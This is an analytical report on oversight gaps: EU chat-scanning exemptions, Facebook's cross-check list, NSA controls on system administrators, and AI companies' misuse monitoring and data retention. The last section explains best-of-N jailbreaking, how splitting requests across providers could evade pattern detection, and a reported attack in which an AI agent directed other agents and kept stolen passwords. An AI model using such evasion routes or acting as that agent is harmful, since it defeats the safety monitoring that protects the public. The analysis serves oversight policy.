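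These figures are all shares of reports. A false positive rate normally means the share of innocent messages that a scanner flags, which can be tiny even when most reports are wrong. Suppose people send a billion pictures, 1,000 of them illegal. A scanner that catches 900 of those and wrongly flags one innocent picture in a million will produce about 1,900 reports, of which about 1,000, or 53%, will be mistakes.

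Supporters of scanning tend to quote the accuracy of the software instead. A common figure for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's tool for matching known images, is one false match in 50 billion. This figure and the German one can both be true, because the PhotoDNA figure doesn't apply to new images, which software has to classify rather than match, and because some useless reports aren't software errors. The scanner may correctly match a picture that is legal in Germany, or a teenager may have sent their own photo.

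The police figures are more useful for judging how much work scanning creates and how many private pictures reach strangers for no good reason. They can't show how often scanning would wrongly flag the average user. The Danish draft would not have settled that question, since it set no maximum error rate and only required technology that keeps errors as low as possible.

### From compulsory to voluntary scanning

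The exclusion of state accounts came and went with the detection orders.

| Council text | Compulsory scanning | State accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, June 2024 | Known and new images | Excluded |
| Hungary, September 2024 | Known images only | Excluded |
| Poland, January 2025 | None | Clause gone |
| Denmark, October 2025 | Known and new images | Excluded |
| Council position, November 2025 | None | No orders to exempt them from |

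The Belgian text failed to win enough support in June 2024. In a Council of the EU draft of 24 September 2024, the Hungarian presidency limited the orders to known images, but that failed too. In a Council draft of 28 January 2025, Poland then deleted Articles 7 to 11, which contained the orders and the exclusion, and proposed making the permission for voluntary scanning permanent instead.

Denmark brought the orders back in July. The Council of the EU's *LEWP-P meeting on 11 July 2025* (2025), Denmark's briefing for the other governments, explains that negotiators were "running out of viable options" and that Denmark had returned to the Belgian approach. TechRadar's *A "political blackmail"* describes a leaked memo saying that the Council's lawyers still thought the plan violated fundamental rights. On 8 October the text again lacked support. A later paper from the Council of the EU (2025)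 says the presidency understood that governments objected only to the detection obligations, so the exclusion of state accounts probably had little to do with the failure.

Denmark dropped all compulsory scanning on 6 November, as Agence Europe's *Online criminal child sexual abuse content* reported, and the Council agreed its position on 26 November. The remaining provisions, described in Pingen's *CSAM Regulation* (2025), were duties to assess and reduce risk, orders to remove or block illegal material, the EU Centre, and permanent permission for voluntary scanning. The EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the change but noted that the text counts voluntary activities among the ways to reduce risk. A company under pressure to show that it has reduced risk may therefore feel obliged to scan.

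In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary permission, which lapsed after 3 April. According to Breyer, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep scanning anyway. The proposed extension returned unchanged in July for a second reading, at which it would pass unless an absolute majority of members voted against it. Opponents fell short, as the legal scholar Stephan Dreyer explains in Leibniz-HBI's *EU Extends Voluntary Chat Control* (2026). National governments then adopted the extension as Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which runs until 2028.

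Dreyer and Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) both describe end-to-end encrypted chats as exempt from this regulation. Even without that exemption, a company that cannot read its users' messages would have no duty to start scanning them, because the regulation only permits scanning.

Accounts of the planned permanent law differ more. Breyer's comparison of the negotiating positions lists encrypted apps as covered by the Council's version, while the EFF reports strong protection for encryption. Both can be right, because the law can require encrypted apps to assess their risks without requiring them to scan messages. In June 2024, the promise not to weaken encryption began "Without prejudice to Article 10a", the article on scanning at upload, so it did not rule out client-side scanning. The later Polish draft removed the scanning orders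 and said that companies need not decrypt anything. The EFF still wants the law to state explicitly that client-side scanning is incompatible with encryption.

No special exclusion of state accounts appears to remain. The clause limited detection orders, so a company scanning voluntarily can treat a police officer's email like anyone else's. The Polish draft's definitions cover only publicly available messaging services, which leaves closed networks outside the permanent law, whether they belong to an army or a law firm.

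The exclusion could return if compulsory scanning does. According to a Council of the EU paper from June 2026, neither the governments nor Parliament were asking for generalised detection orders. But *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reports that talks on 29 June ended without a final deal because detection remained unresolved, and that they were due to continue under Ireland's presidency, which runs to the end of December. Parliament's position allows scanning only of people or groups whom a judge has reason to suspect. A blanket exclusion for police accounts would then be much harder to defend, because the judge would already have grounds to suspect the particular officer and could decide how to protect any secrets on the phone.

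## Facebook's separate review for prominent users

Facebook's cross-check programme, which also runs on Instagram, gives some users' posts extra reviews before the company will remove them. The company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021, has never published the list of these users, so critics cannot quote it as they could the EU clause. It also does not tell the users that they are on the list.

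When software or a reviewer decides that an ordinary user's post breaks the rules, Facebook usually removes the post or covers it with a warning. A listed user's post stays up, and people can keep sharing it, until more reviewers have looked at it. Meta says the same rules apply to everyone, so the exemption is in how it enforces them.

### Getting onto the list

Cross-check began in 2013. Until September 2020, most employees could add a user to its lists, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. After that, only a designated group could, though any one member could still add a name without anyone else's approval. Meta didn't set general criteria for adding and removing names until 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that the programme covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Meta's figure for October 2021 was about 660,000, though the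 two figures may not measure the same thing.

The lists include politicians, government bodies, publishers, celebrities and human rights defenders. They also include valuable advertisers, whom Meta says it lists partly "to protect revenue". Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to sort out a mistake. If a wrongful removal was likely to reach the chief executive or chief operating officer, Meta gave the account a tag for "extremely high severity".

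### Up to five reviews

The fullest account of the process is the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, from December 2022. The Board is a panel of outsiders that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions.

When software or a reviewer flagged a listed user's post, a regional team that knew the local language reviewed it. If that team also thought the post broke the rules, it went to the Early Response Team, the first group allowed to remove it. This team could also excuse a post because it was newsworthy or did not violate the spirit of the rule. Most ordinary users' posts never reached anyone who could make such exceptions. Difficult cases went to a wider group that included public policy, communications and legal staff, and a few went to the company's leadership.

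Any reviewer could end the process by clearing the post, whereas removal required every reviewer along the way to find a violation. Suppose that each reviewer is right nine times in ten, independently of the others. A listed user's post that really does break the rules then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of coming down after two extra reviews, and a 66% chance after four. A harmless post that Facebook flagged by mistake has only a 1% chance of coming down after two. The design is good at preventing wrongful removals, but it also lets more real violations through. (The Early Response Team relied on the regional team's notes and translations, so real reviews were not independent, and both effects were probably smaller.)

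Meta told the Oversight Board that these reviews took more than five days on average to reach a final decision. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta also said that posts get most of their views soon after they go up. A listed user's post could therefore break the rules and still reach most of its audience before Meta removed it.

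In late 2021 Meta added a second kind of review, in which an algorithm picks out posts that Facebook may have flagged wrongly, whoever wrote them. But staff had to review listed users' posts first, and if nobody reached an ordinary user's post within two to four days, Facebook went ahead with the original penalty. So when Meta was short of reviewers, ordinary users lost their posts while listed users' posts stayed up for longer. Reviewers cleared 70–80% of the posts they reached in this second review, so many of those they never reached were probably harmless too.

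Some accounts had a more complete exemption through what Meta calls "technical corrections", which automatically block a particular penalty against a particular account. When the Board asked, this was happening about a thousand times a day. One use, which seems reasonable, is to protect reputable publishers who post so often that they set off the spam filter. But Meta admitted that different teams had applied overlapping corrections to the same accounts, and that some accounts had escaped many kinds of penalty without anyone intending it.

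### What the leaked documents showed

The Wall Street Journal described cross-check in September 2021, using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. It reported that users on the cross-check list got 24 hours to edit or delete an offending post and so avoid a penalty. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes an internal review from 2019 that found favouritism to be widespread and "not publicly defensible". The review included the claim that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences", which was an overstatement, since Facebook did remove some of their posts. The review is still good evidence, because Facebook wrote it for internal use and had little reason to exaggerate its own faults.

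The Oversight Board had found out about cross-check only a few months earlier, when it asked whether Donald Trump's account had received special treatment. Facebook told the Board that the programme covered only a small number of decisions, and the Board later rebuked the company for not being open about it (Hou, 2021, *Facebook oversight board rebukes company over VIP program*). Facebook tried to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day, and cross-check sent roughly 0.01% of flagged content to reviewers who could grant exceptions, which would be about 10,000 items a day. But many of those items came from the accounts with the largest audiences, so the small share of decisions understated the programme's importance.

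After the leak, Facebook asked the Board for advice on cross-check. The Board put 74 questions to the company, which answered 58 in full. It also asked repeatedly to see the list. Meta refused on privacy grounds, then sent a version without names almost five months after the first request. For a quarter of the Instagram accounts on it, the Board could not tell the user's country or whether the user was a politician or a business partner.

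### The Neymar post

In 2019 the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing nude pictures of a woman who had accused him of rape, an accusation he denied. Facebook's rules forbid intimate images posted without the subject's consent, and it usually disabled an account after one offence. But Facebook blocked its moderators from removing Neymar's post for more than 24 hours, according to The Swaddle's *High-profile users often get a free pass to violate Facebook's rules*. The Oversight Board cites a press report that people viewed the video 56 million times before it came down.

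Meta told the Board that a backlog had caused the delay. The Board found it hard to see why such a post, from an account with more than 100 million followers, would not reach the front of any queue that ranked posts by severity.

According to Facebook's internal review, as quoted by The Swaddle, staff took Neymar's case to the company's leadership and then left his accounts active, "a departure from our usual 'one strike' profile disable policy". A backlog therefore cannot explain why he kept them. Cross-check exists to prevent mistaken removals, and nobody appears to have argued that removing these pictures would be a mistake. The special treatment had expanded from checking whether a post broke the rules to deciding whether its author should face the normal penalty.

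The Board notes that Meta later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook. The timing doesn't prove a favour, just as it didn't in the case of the senator's husband who came off the airport watch list. Meta's own record that it departed from its policy is much better evidence.

### Meta's case for extra review

In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Facebook's head of global affairs defends the system by arguing that a company reviewing billions of posts will make mistakes, and that some matter more than others (Clegg, 2021). His examples are mistakes affecting activists who draw attention to violence, journalists in conflict zones, and pages that very large numbers of people see. The Board accepted that scale was a real problem. Even if Facebook were right 99% of the time, it would make a million mistakes a day. The R Street Institute,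 an American think tank, told the Board that a system like cross-check was valuable and arguably necessary, but wanted far more transparency.

A large audience is a good reason to decide carefully and quickly whether to remove a post, but it is not in itself a reason to leave the post up in the meantime. When an account has 100 million followers, wrongly removing a post deprives many people of it, but wrongly leaving one up exposes the same people to it.

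Whether delaying removal until after review does more good than harm depends partly on what share of the held posts are innocent. Meta told the Board that this share ranged from 30% to 90% for listed users over different periods. At 30%, seven posts in ten broke the rules, so waiting is worthwhile only if a wrongful removal does more than about 2.3 times the harm of leaving up a bad post during the review. At 90%, waiting is worthwhile if a wrongful removal does more than a ninth as much harm. For intimate images, leaving up a bad post could easily do much more harm than a wrongful removal.

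These calculations assume that the final reviewers were right. Meta gave the Board no indication that it checked whether cross-check's decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones, so a high figure could also mean that reviewers were lenient with prominent users.

### Why the Board thought business came first

The Oversight Board concluded that cross-check seemed designed more to satisfy business concerns than to protect the vulnerable voices that Meta said it protected. The Board's best evidence is how Meta chose users for the list. A dedicated team made sure that every eligible government official was on it, and businesses could qualify by the amount they spent or earned on Meta's platforms. Journalists and human rights defenders, whom Clegg cited to justify the programme, had the least reliable way onto the list, because Meta had no comprehensive system for adding them and relied on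 scattered decisions by staff who knew the region.

The Board also points out that the United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the content reviewed through the lists. Meta earned about 12 times as much per user there as in Asia-Pacific. These figures fit a commercial motive but don't establish one, because the region may have more people with large international followings.

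A company may reasonably want to avoid annoying its best customers, and some AI companies also make monitoring exceptions for business customers. But much of the harm from Meta's separate review falls on other people. An advertiser can complain to an executive when Facebook wrongly deletes its post, while someone harassed in a post that Facebook leaves up probably can't.

The Board asked Meta to reform the lists rather than abolish them. Meta would use published criteria to select people whose posts matter to the public, such as journalists, candidates and human rights defenders, and would let them apply. Commercial partners could also have extra review, but in a separate queue or at lower priority, and would lose it if they kept breaking the rules. The Board wanted Meta to hide or remove the most harmful posts while reviewers considered them. It also wanted Meta to label the accounts of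 listed officials, media organisations and business partners, but not those of human rights defenders, whom a label might endanger.

### What Meta accepted

In March 2023 Meta answered the Board's 32 recommendations one by one.

| Reply | What the Board had asked for |
|---|---|
| Accepted in full (11) | Reviewers with regional and language knowledge; action on severe posts during review; an end to the backlog; reviewers able to grant exceptions for posts of public importance; limits on technical corrections; searches for accidental exemptions; appeals to the Board; use of data on wrongly penalised accounts; periodic reviews; a public description of the system; access for researchers |
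| Accepted in part (15) | Separate public-interest and business lists; review free of business considerations; public criteria; nominations by civil society; independent teams to choose names; a second employee to approve each name; removal of repeat offenders; yearly audits of the lists; reserved capacity for unlisted users; faster review; no automatic priority for listed users; audits of technical corrections; wider internal appeals; use of past results to set penalties during review; regular public reports |
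| Still assessing (1) | Telling listed users and letting them decline |
| Refused (5) | Applications from users; an extra promise from listed users to follow the rules; public labels; notices to people who report a listed account; figures on views of bad posts during review |

Some of Meta's "in part" replies were close to refusals. The Board wanted at least two employees to approve each new name, but Meta said this would take too much staff time and offered training and audits instead. The Board also wanted the lists separated, and Meta promised to distinguish public from business interests "wherever possible".

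Meta refused the labels because they might attract hackers and encourage people to exploit the system. That is a fair concern for an activist, whom the Board would have left unlabelled anyway, but less convincing for a government ministry that everyone already assumes is on the list. Meta also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts received during review, on the grounds that it already published general figures on harmful content. The security concern doesn't apply there, since a total would identify nobody.

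The Board has limited power over cross-check. Its recommendations do not bind Meta, and in May and June 2022 an average of 35% of the content in cross-check could not be appealed to the Board. Verfassungsblog's *Articulating Legitimacy through Policy Recommendations* (2022) adds that the Board's own structure repeats some of the design choices it criticises in Meta's. Governments have a faster way to seek the removal of content, because the teams that handle their requests can act immediately, even against a listed user.

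### Cross-check since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace outside fact-checkers with notes written by users. *Mark Zuckerberg takes a cue from Elon Musk* (Botros, 2025) reports the change and Zuckerberg's claim that moderation had gone too far. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* called the announcements the company's most significant changes to moderation since the aftermath of the 2016 election. Meta kept cross-check, which it had already begun to expand in late 2024. A programme for preventing mistaken removals suits a company that thinks it removes too much.

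The expansion undid some of what Meta had promised the Board. In its report on the second half of 2024, Meta said it had moved its regional teams to the final stage of review, which left them without the capacity to look regularly for people who should be on the lists. It downgraded two recommendations to "assessing feasibility": the one on having independent teams choose names, and the one on searching for accidental exemptions, which it had earlier accepted in full. Meta's human rights staff could still nominate people, but the company said it would not disclose how many had joined the lists this way.

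In March 2025 the cross-check teams asked the Board how to cover more users. Meta says one result was more investment in a system that sends a post to several reviewers and follows the majority decision. This could give ordinary users some of the protection that prominent users already have. Unlike the process for listed users, it doesn't let a single reviewer end the review by clearing the post.

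Meta has kept the lists, which it renamed in April 2024. Its public description of them was still online in June 2026, with a form for users who want to be removed. Meta will not tell those users whether they were on a list. The only figure it gives for the number of listed accounts is from October 2021.

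## The National Security Agency and its own system administrators

Meta knew which users it treated differently, but in 2013 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, did not know how many people had privileged access to its own computers. That June, newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the agency in Hawaii. The documents showed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

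### Why administrators are hard to watch

System administrators install software, create accounts, repair faults and back up files. Ordinary employees can open only the files their accounts allow, but administrators often set those permissions. They may also need access to a whole folder to repair it or back it up. As a result, they can often read, copy and change files that have nothing to do with their work.

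Those files can include the logs, automatic records of who opened or copied what. An investigator who suspects misuse will usually start with the logs, but an administrator may be able to delete entries or switch off the recording. At a hearing in June 2013, General Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said administrators help "set the conditions, the auditing and stuff" on part of a network, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *House Select Intelligence Committee Holds Hearing*.

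The usual remedy is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate machine that other people run, so that no one person can both take a file and erase the record of it. Those other people are administrators too, so somebody still has to watch them. Any organisation with computers faces this problem, including AI companies.

Alexander also told the hearing that searches of the NSA's databases were "100 percent auditable". But he said Snowden had access to internal pages about how the agency worked, which the NSA kept separate from the communications it collected. Close checks on analysts' searches would have revealed little about what an administrator did with those pages.

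### The Hawaii site in 2013

The NSA had about 1,000 system administrators, most of them contractors, The Washington Times (2013) reported from the hearing. Alexander traced this reliance to a decision about 14 years earlier to outsource government computing, according to DVIDS's *NSA Director*.

After an Army private gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks in 2010, the White House told spy agencies to install software that would flag unusual behaviour on classified systems. The NSA had not installed the latest version at its Hawaii site when Snowden started there in spring 2013, according to *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. An official said the site lacked the bandwidth to run it properly. Other officials said the same problem had made intelligence agencies slower than the rest of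 the government to install the software.

The explanation is plausible but doesn't excuse much. The Hawaii site opened in January 2012, more than a year after the White House began this work, so the NSA had time to plan for the software. The agency could also have required a second administrator to approve the riskiest actions, even on a slow network.

The software might not have caught Snowden anyway. He began copying documents in 2012, in an earlier job for the NSA, and administrators have ordinary reasons to move large numbers of files. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) reports that a fellow administrator noticed Snowden was storing far more data than most employees and asked him why, and that Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

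Vetting was the main compensating check. Snowden had a top secret clearance, but the investigators who renewed it in 2011 never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, who had repeatedly counselled him about his behaviour. Their only character references came from his mother and his girlfriend. The House committee was hostile to Snowden and did not interview him, but on this point it relied on the government's own review of the investigation. Snowden passed a lie-detector test on his second attempt, before moving to Hawaii in March 2012. The committee says his mass copying began that July, so even a perfect test of his past conduct would have missed it.

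### Twelve cases of deliberate misuse

In August 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA's inspector general how often staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance tools. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that it knew of 12 confirmed cases since the start of 2003, had two more investigations open and was reviewing another allegation. Many of the cases involved staff looking up a spouse, girlfriend or boyfriend.

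Alexander had told the House hearing in June that the agency had "not seen one of our analysts willfully do something wrong". The question was about spying on Americans, and most of the 12 cases involved foreigners, so he may have meant only that no analyst had willfully spied on Americans. But in one of the 12, a member of the military searched for an American ex-girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access.

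| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person's own admission or a lie-detector test | 5 |
| An audit of searches | 4 |
| Suspicion by the person targeted | 1 |
| A report from the NSA's compliance office | 1 |
| Not stated | 1 |

One audit uncovered the searches for the ex-girlfriend within four days. But another employee looked up his girlfriend's phone records in 2004, and the agency learned of it only in 2011, when he was about to take a lie-detector test. A third listened to women's phone calls from about 1998 to 2003. He was caught after one of the women, a foreigner who worked for the US government, suspected he was listening and told a colleague.

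Even if an audit also uncovered the unexplained case, audits and the compliance office found only half of the known cases. If any cases remain undiscovered, their share of the total is lower. *NSA employee spied on nine women without detection, internal file shows*, a Guardian story archived by News Sniffer, pointed out that there could be many more cases than the few listed.

How much larger the true number is depends on how often people confess. If one in four of the people the agency's checks missed later confessed, five confessions would mean 20 missed cases. Subtracting those five and the one caught through a woman's suspicion leaves 14 unknown cases. If half confessed, there would be ten missed cases and four unknown ones. Nobody knows the real rate, and a few people confessed so soon that an audit might still have caught them.

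The NSA's checks may have improved over the decade, since all four cases that audits discovered involved misuse from 2005 or later. But in 2011 the NSA discovered an employee's monitoring of her boyfriend's phone only because she mentioned it during an investigation into something else.

The inspector general did not identify any of the 12 as a system administrator. That is weak evidence that administrators behaved better, because an audit would miss anyone who could alter the logs.

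Being caught often had limited consequences. Seven of the nine civilians retired or resigned before the disciplinary process ended, and the letter mentions no prosecutions.

### What the NSA repaired

In July 2013 Alexander announced a "two-man rule" that let administrators access or move key information only with another administrator present. The agency would also lock its server rooms and require two people to enter them. He warned that the NSA had some 15,000 sites to fix. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, called two-man control effective but expensive, and noted that the US Navy had adopted a similar rule for encryption keys after one of its officers sold some to the Soviet Union.

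The rule works because a thief needs an accomplice. If one administrator in a thousand would steal documents, and the agency pairs them at random, both members would be willing in only about one pair in a million. The protection is much weaker if the second person isn't paying attention or trusts the first. The colleague who asked Snowden about his storage had noticed something odd but didn't stop him.

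Alexander also planned to cut about 90% of system administrators by automating their work, The Fiscal Times reported. These changes were part of Secure the Net, a programme of 40 security measures. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

Congress ordered an outside check, and the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven measures that the auditors considered especially important.

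| Measure | Finding |
|---|---|
| Limit each administrator's access according to their tasks | Done |
| Count the system administrators | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two forms of identification when administrators log in | Partly done |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
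| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

The auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks at three of them, inside the rooms that the two-person rule was supposed to protect.

The NSA did worst at making the cuts in access it had promised. It had kept its count of privileged users in a spreadsheet that it no longer had. Its list of people allowed to move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. After the leak, the agency withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. It reported the new count as a reduction, although it had no reliable earlier figure for comparison. The number of privileged users then kept rising. The government blacked out the figures before releasing the audit, so the public can't compare them with Alexander's target of a 90% cut.

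The NSA told the auditors that its progress was "a good news story" and that it had to balance security against a mission that changed daily. It also said it had acted urgently after the leak, which was reasonable in the summer of 2013. But it did not finish assessing the risks to its systems until April 2016, and in some cases it documented its work only after reporting a measure complete. The NSA's chief information officer agreed with every recommendation, but the Department of Defense Inspector General found that the agency's plan for stronger logins still left out some administrators.

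The audit was a compensating check, since it came from outside the NSA and contradicted what the agency had told Congress. The public saw it only because The New York Times sued for its release, as Matthew Kahn explained on the legal site Lawfare.

### Jack Teixeira's colleagues

Another leak, in 2023, showed that monitoring depends on people as well as software. Jack Teixeira, a junior airman in computer support at a Massachusetts Air National Guard base, shared classified documents in an online chat group. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year prison sentence.

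The Air Force's inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit knew he had been seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit*. There was no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking it. The inspector general also blamed poor supervision of the night shift and inconsistent guidance on reporting security incidents.

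People also confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. That confusion is especially dangerous with computer staff, who need access to keep a system working but rarely need to read the documents on it.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander. These punishments give colleagues elsewhere a strong reason to report warning signs. They could also encourage people to protect themselves by reporting anything unusual, which would overwhelm investigators with trivial reports.

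### The costs of watching insiders

Schneier estimates in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs, while a top secret clearance costs the government about $4,000. The difference helps explain why agencies rely so heavily on vetting. But agencies don't have to assign a second person to every task. If 1,000 administrators needed one for 5% of their working hours, the agency would need the equivalent of 50 extra staff. Requiring two people only for the riskiest actions, such as changing logs or copying files in bulk, would keep most of the benefit.

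Restricting access can also slow the work. Alexander told the House hearing that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies had moved from a "need to know" to a "need to share", because failures to share information had left them unable to connect the clues. Cutting back too far on sharing could bring that problem back.

Monitoring will also put honest people under suspicion. If software wrongly flags 1% of 1,000 administrators each year, ten of them will have to explain themselves, perhaps in a year with no leaker. Investigators can limit the damage by treating an alert as a reason to ask a question rather than as evidence of guilt.

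The effect on lawful whistleblowers is harder to judge, because someone who decides not to complain leaves no record. An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing for an inspector general may read files outside their normal duties, which can look like preparation for a leak. If the monitoring system alerts the managers responsible for the wrongdoing, they may learn of the complaint before the inspector general does.

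Snowden said that he had raised concerns inside the NSA and would have faced retaliation for pressing them. The House Intelligence Committee found no evidence that he took any concern about surveillance to an oversight official. It argued that the law would have protected him if he had come to the committee, and that contractors regularly did so. But Congress did not specifically ban retaliation against intelligence contractors until 2018.

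The committee's own review also contains some evidence for Snowden's side. In 2012 he copied a senior executive into an argument about a faulty software update. The official in charge of his contract told him that no contractor should "call out or point fingers at any government manager", whether or not he agreed with the manager. The rebuke was about a technical dispute and Snowden's manners, so it doesn't prove that the NSA would have punished a complaint about surveillance. But a contractor who received it could reasonably have doubted that complaints were welcome.

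## How AI companies monitor their customers, and which customers they do not

AI companies mainly monitor their customers. Someone who asks a commercial AI model for help with a cyberattack usually leaves a record on the company's computers, and an employee may read it. But some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record, and people who run a model on their own machines send the company nothing.

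### From a request to a ban

AI companies first screen requests with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in the customer's request and the model's answer. A classifier can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users each time. Requests were rerouted in fewer than 5% of sessions.

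Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days. It then deletes them automatically unless a safety investigation or the law requires otherwise, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. In 2025, OpenAI kept logs for up to 30 days by default on its API, which lets customers' own software use a model. Google kept logs from its Gemini API for 55 days. In the consumer Gemini app, it kept chats for 18 months unless the user changed the setting, and it could keep chats for up to three years if a person had reviewed them.

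Companies store requests because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With a month of records, software can detect that one customer has asked nearly the same question 300 times, a pattern it would miss if it checked each request separately and kept no record.

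If software flags a conversation for possible serious harm, a person may read it. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to do this, and their tools stop them from copying or exporting conversations. Each time they open one, the system records this in a log they cannot alter, though an ordinary system administrator might be able to get around that protection. Eligible organisations can also get records of who looked at their data.

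A reviewer who confirms misuse can have the account banned, and the company may tell the authorities. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, explains that US privacy law lets AI companies monitor users who consent, and lets them disclose a conversation in an emergency that threatens life. As of March 2025, the companies had no clear duty to report most threats. They had to report child sexual abuse material they found, but they did not have to look for it. De Mello Barreto points out that this arrangement can backfire, because a company can avoid having to report by not looking.

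### Summaries of many conversations at once

Anthropic also has a tool called Clio, which shows how people use Claude without requiring staff to read individual chats. An AI model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, and arranges the groups into broader topics. It drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see, for example, that many people want help debugging Python code.

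Clio can also reveal coordinated abuse. Anthropic's 2024 paper on the tool describes a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each request looked fairly ordinary, but together they stood out as a group. Authorised staff could trace a group back to its accounts for safety work.

The paper's main results came from free and Pro accounts on Claude's website, so they provide little information about businesses. Anthropic also ran Clio, a tool for finding patterns across conversations, on some API traffic for safety investigations. It excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so Clio missed some of the customers whose conversations Anthropic could not examine later.

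### What the threat reports count

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its latest public account, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. In most of the operations, AI carried out or coordinated the work itself, according to Reuters. In one attack, which targeted about 50 organisations, an AI agent gave tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions.

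In a separate study, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than these, but chose the cases with enough detail to analyse. These figures show that monitoring catches real attackers, but because they count only the people Anthropic caught, they can't show how common misuse is or whether one type of customer misuses AI more than another.

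The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that the September report included no cases involving Fable or its restricted twin, Mythos, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic required storage for all Fable 5 traffic in that period, so missing records alone don't explain the lack of cases. The stricter classifiers may have worked. But Fable had been on sale for less than three of the nine months, and a complicated operation can take longer than that to find.

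### Business customers with zero data retention

Under zero data retention, an AI company doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers after responding. Classifiers still check each request. OpenAI offers the arrangement to qualifying organisations on its API (*Business data privacy, security, and compliance*). Anthropic limits it to eligible API services and its programming tool, Claude Code, so ordinary subscribers to the Claude app can't get it.

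Zero data retention agreements have exceptions. Whatever the agreement, Anthropic keeps files uploaded through one of its API features until the customer deletes them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them.

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention on its most capable models. Its reason was that some attacks, as in the best-of-N example, show up only across many requests. The change applied to every customer, including those who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their chats for safety purposes.

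Many businesses objected, and in September Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans those records for patterns, and any alert goes to the customer's security team. A public beta opened in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

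| | Standard storage | Zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic or a cloud provider | Nowhere, with some exceptions | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| Software checks each request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software checks across requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | A few approved reviewers | Nobody at Anthropic | The customer's staff |

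Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is a rogue employee, a thief with a stolen password or an AI agent that has exceeded its instructions, because the customer is then the victim and wants to know. It works badly if the customer's own managers are responsible, since they would receive reports about themselves.

OpenAI has planned for that case more explicitly. Its similar system, Private Safety Processing, was in testing in August. It sends OpenAI the type and severity of a suspected misuse but none of the conversation. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. Anthropic says its own system lets it respond to misuse, but its public descriptions don't make clear how much Anthropic learns when the customer receives the alert.

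### Customers reached through a cloud provider

Many businesses use AI models through a cloud company they already pay to store their data, partly to avoid administrative work. Businesses told Anthropic that they have to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts for each new company that handles their data.

Anthropic's 30-day rule also applies to its most capable models on these services, but other companies may hold the records. When customers use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's cloud, Amazon or Google keeps the stored data and, under the new safeguards, also runs the monitoring. An attacker who split the work among Anthropic, Amazon and Google might therefore leave each company with only part of the pattern, unless the companies shared information.

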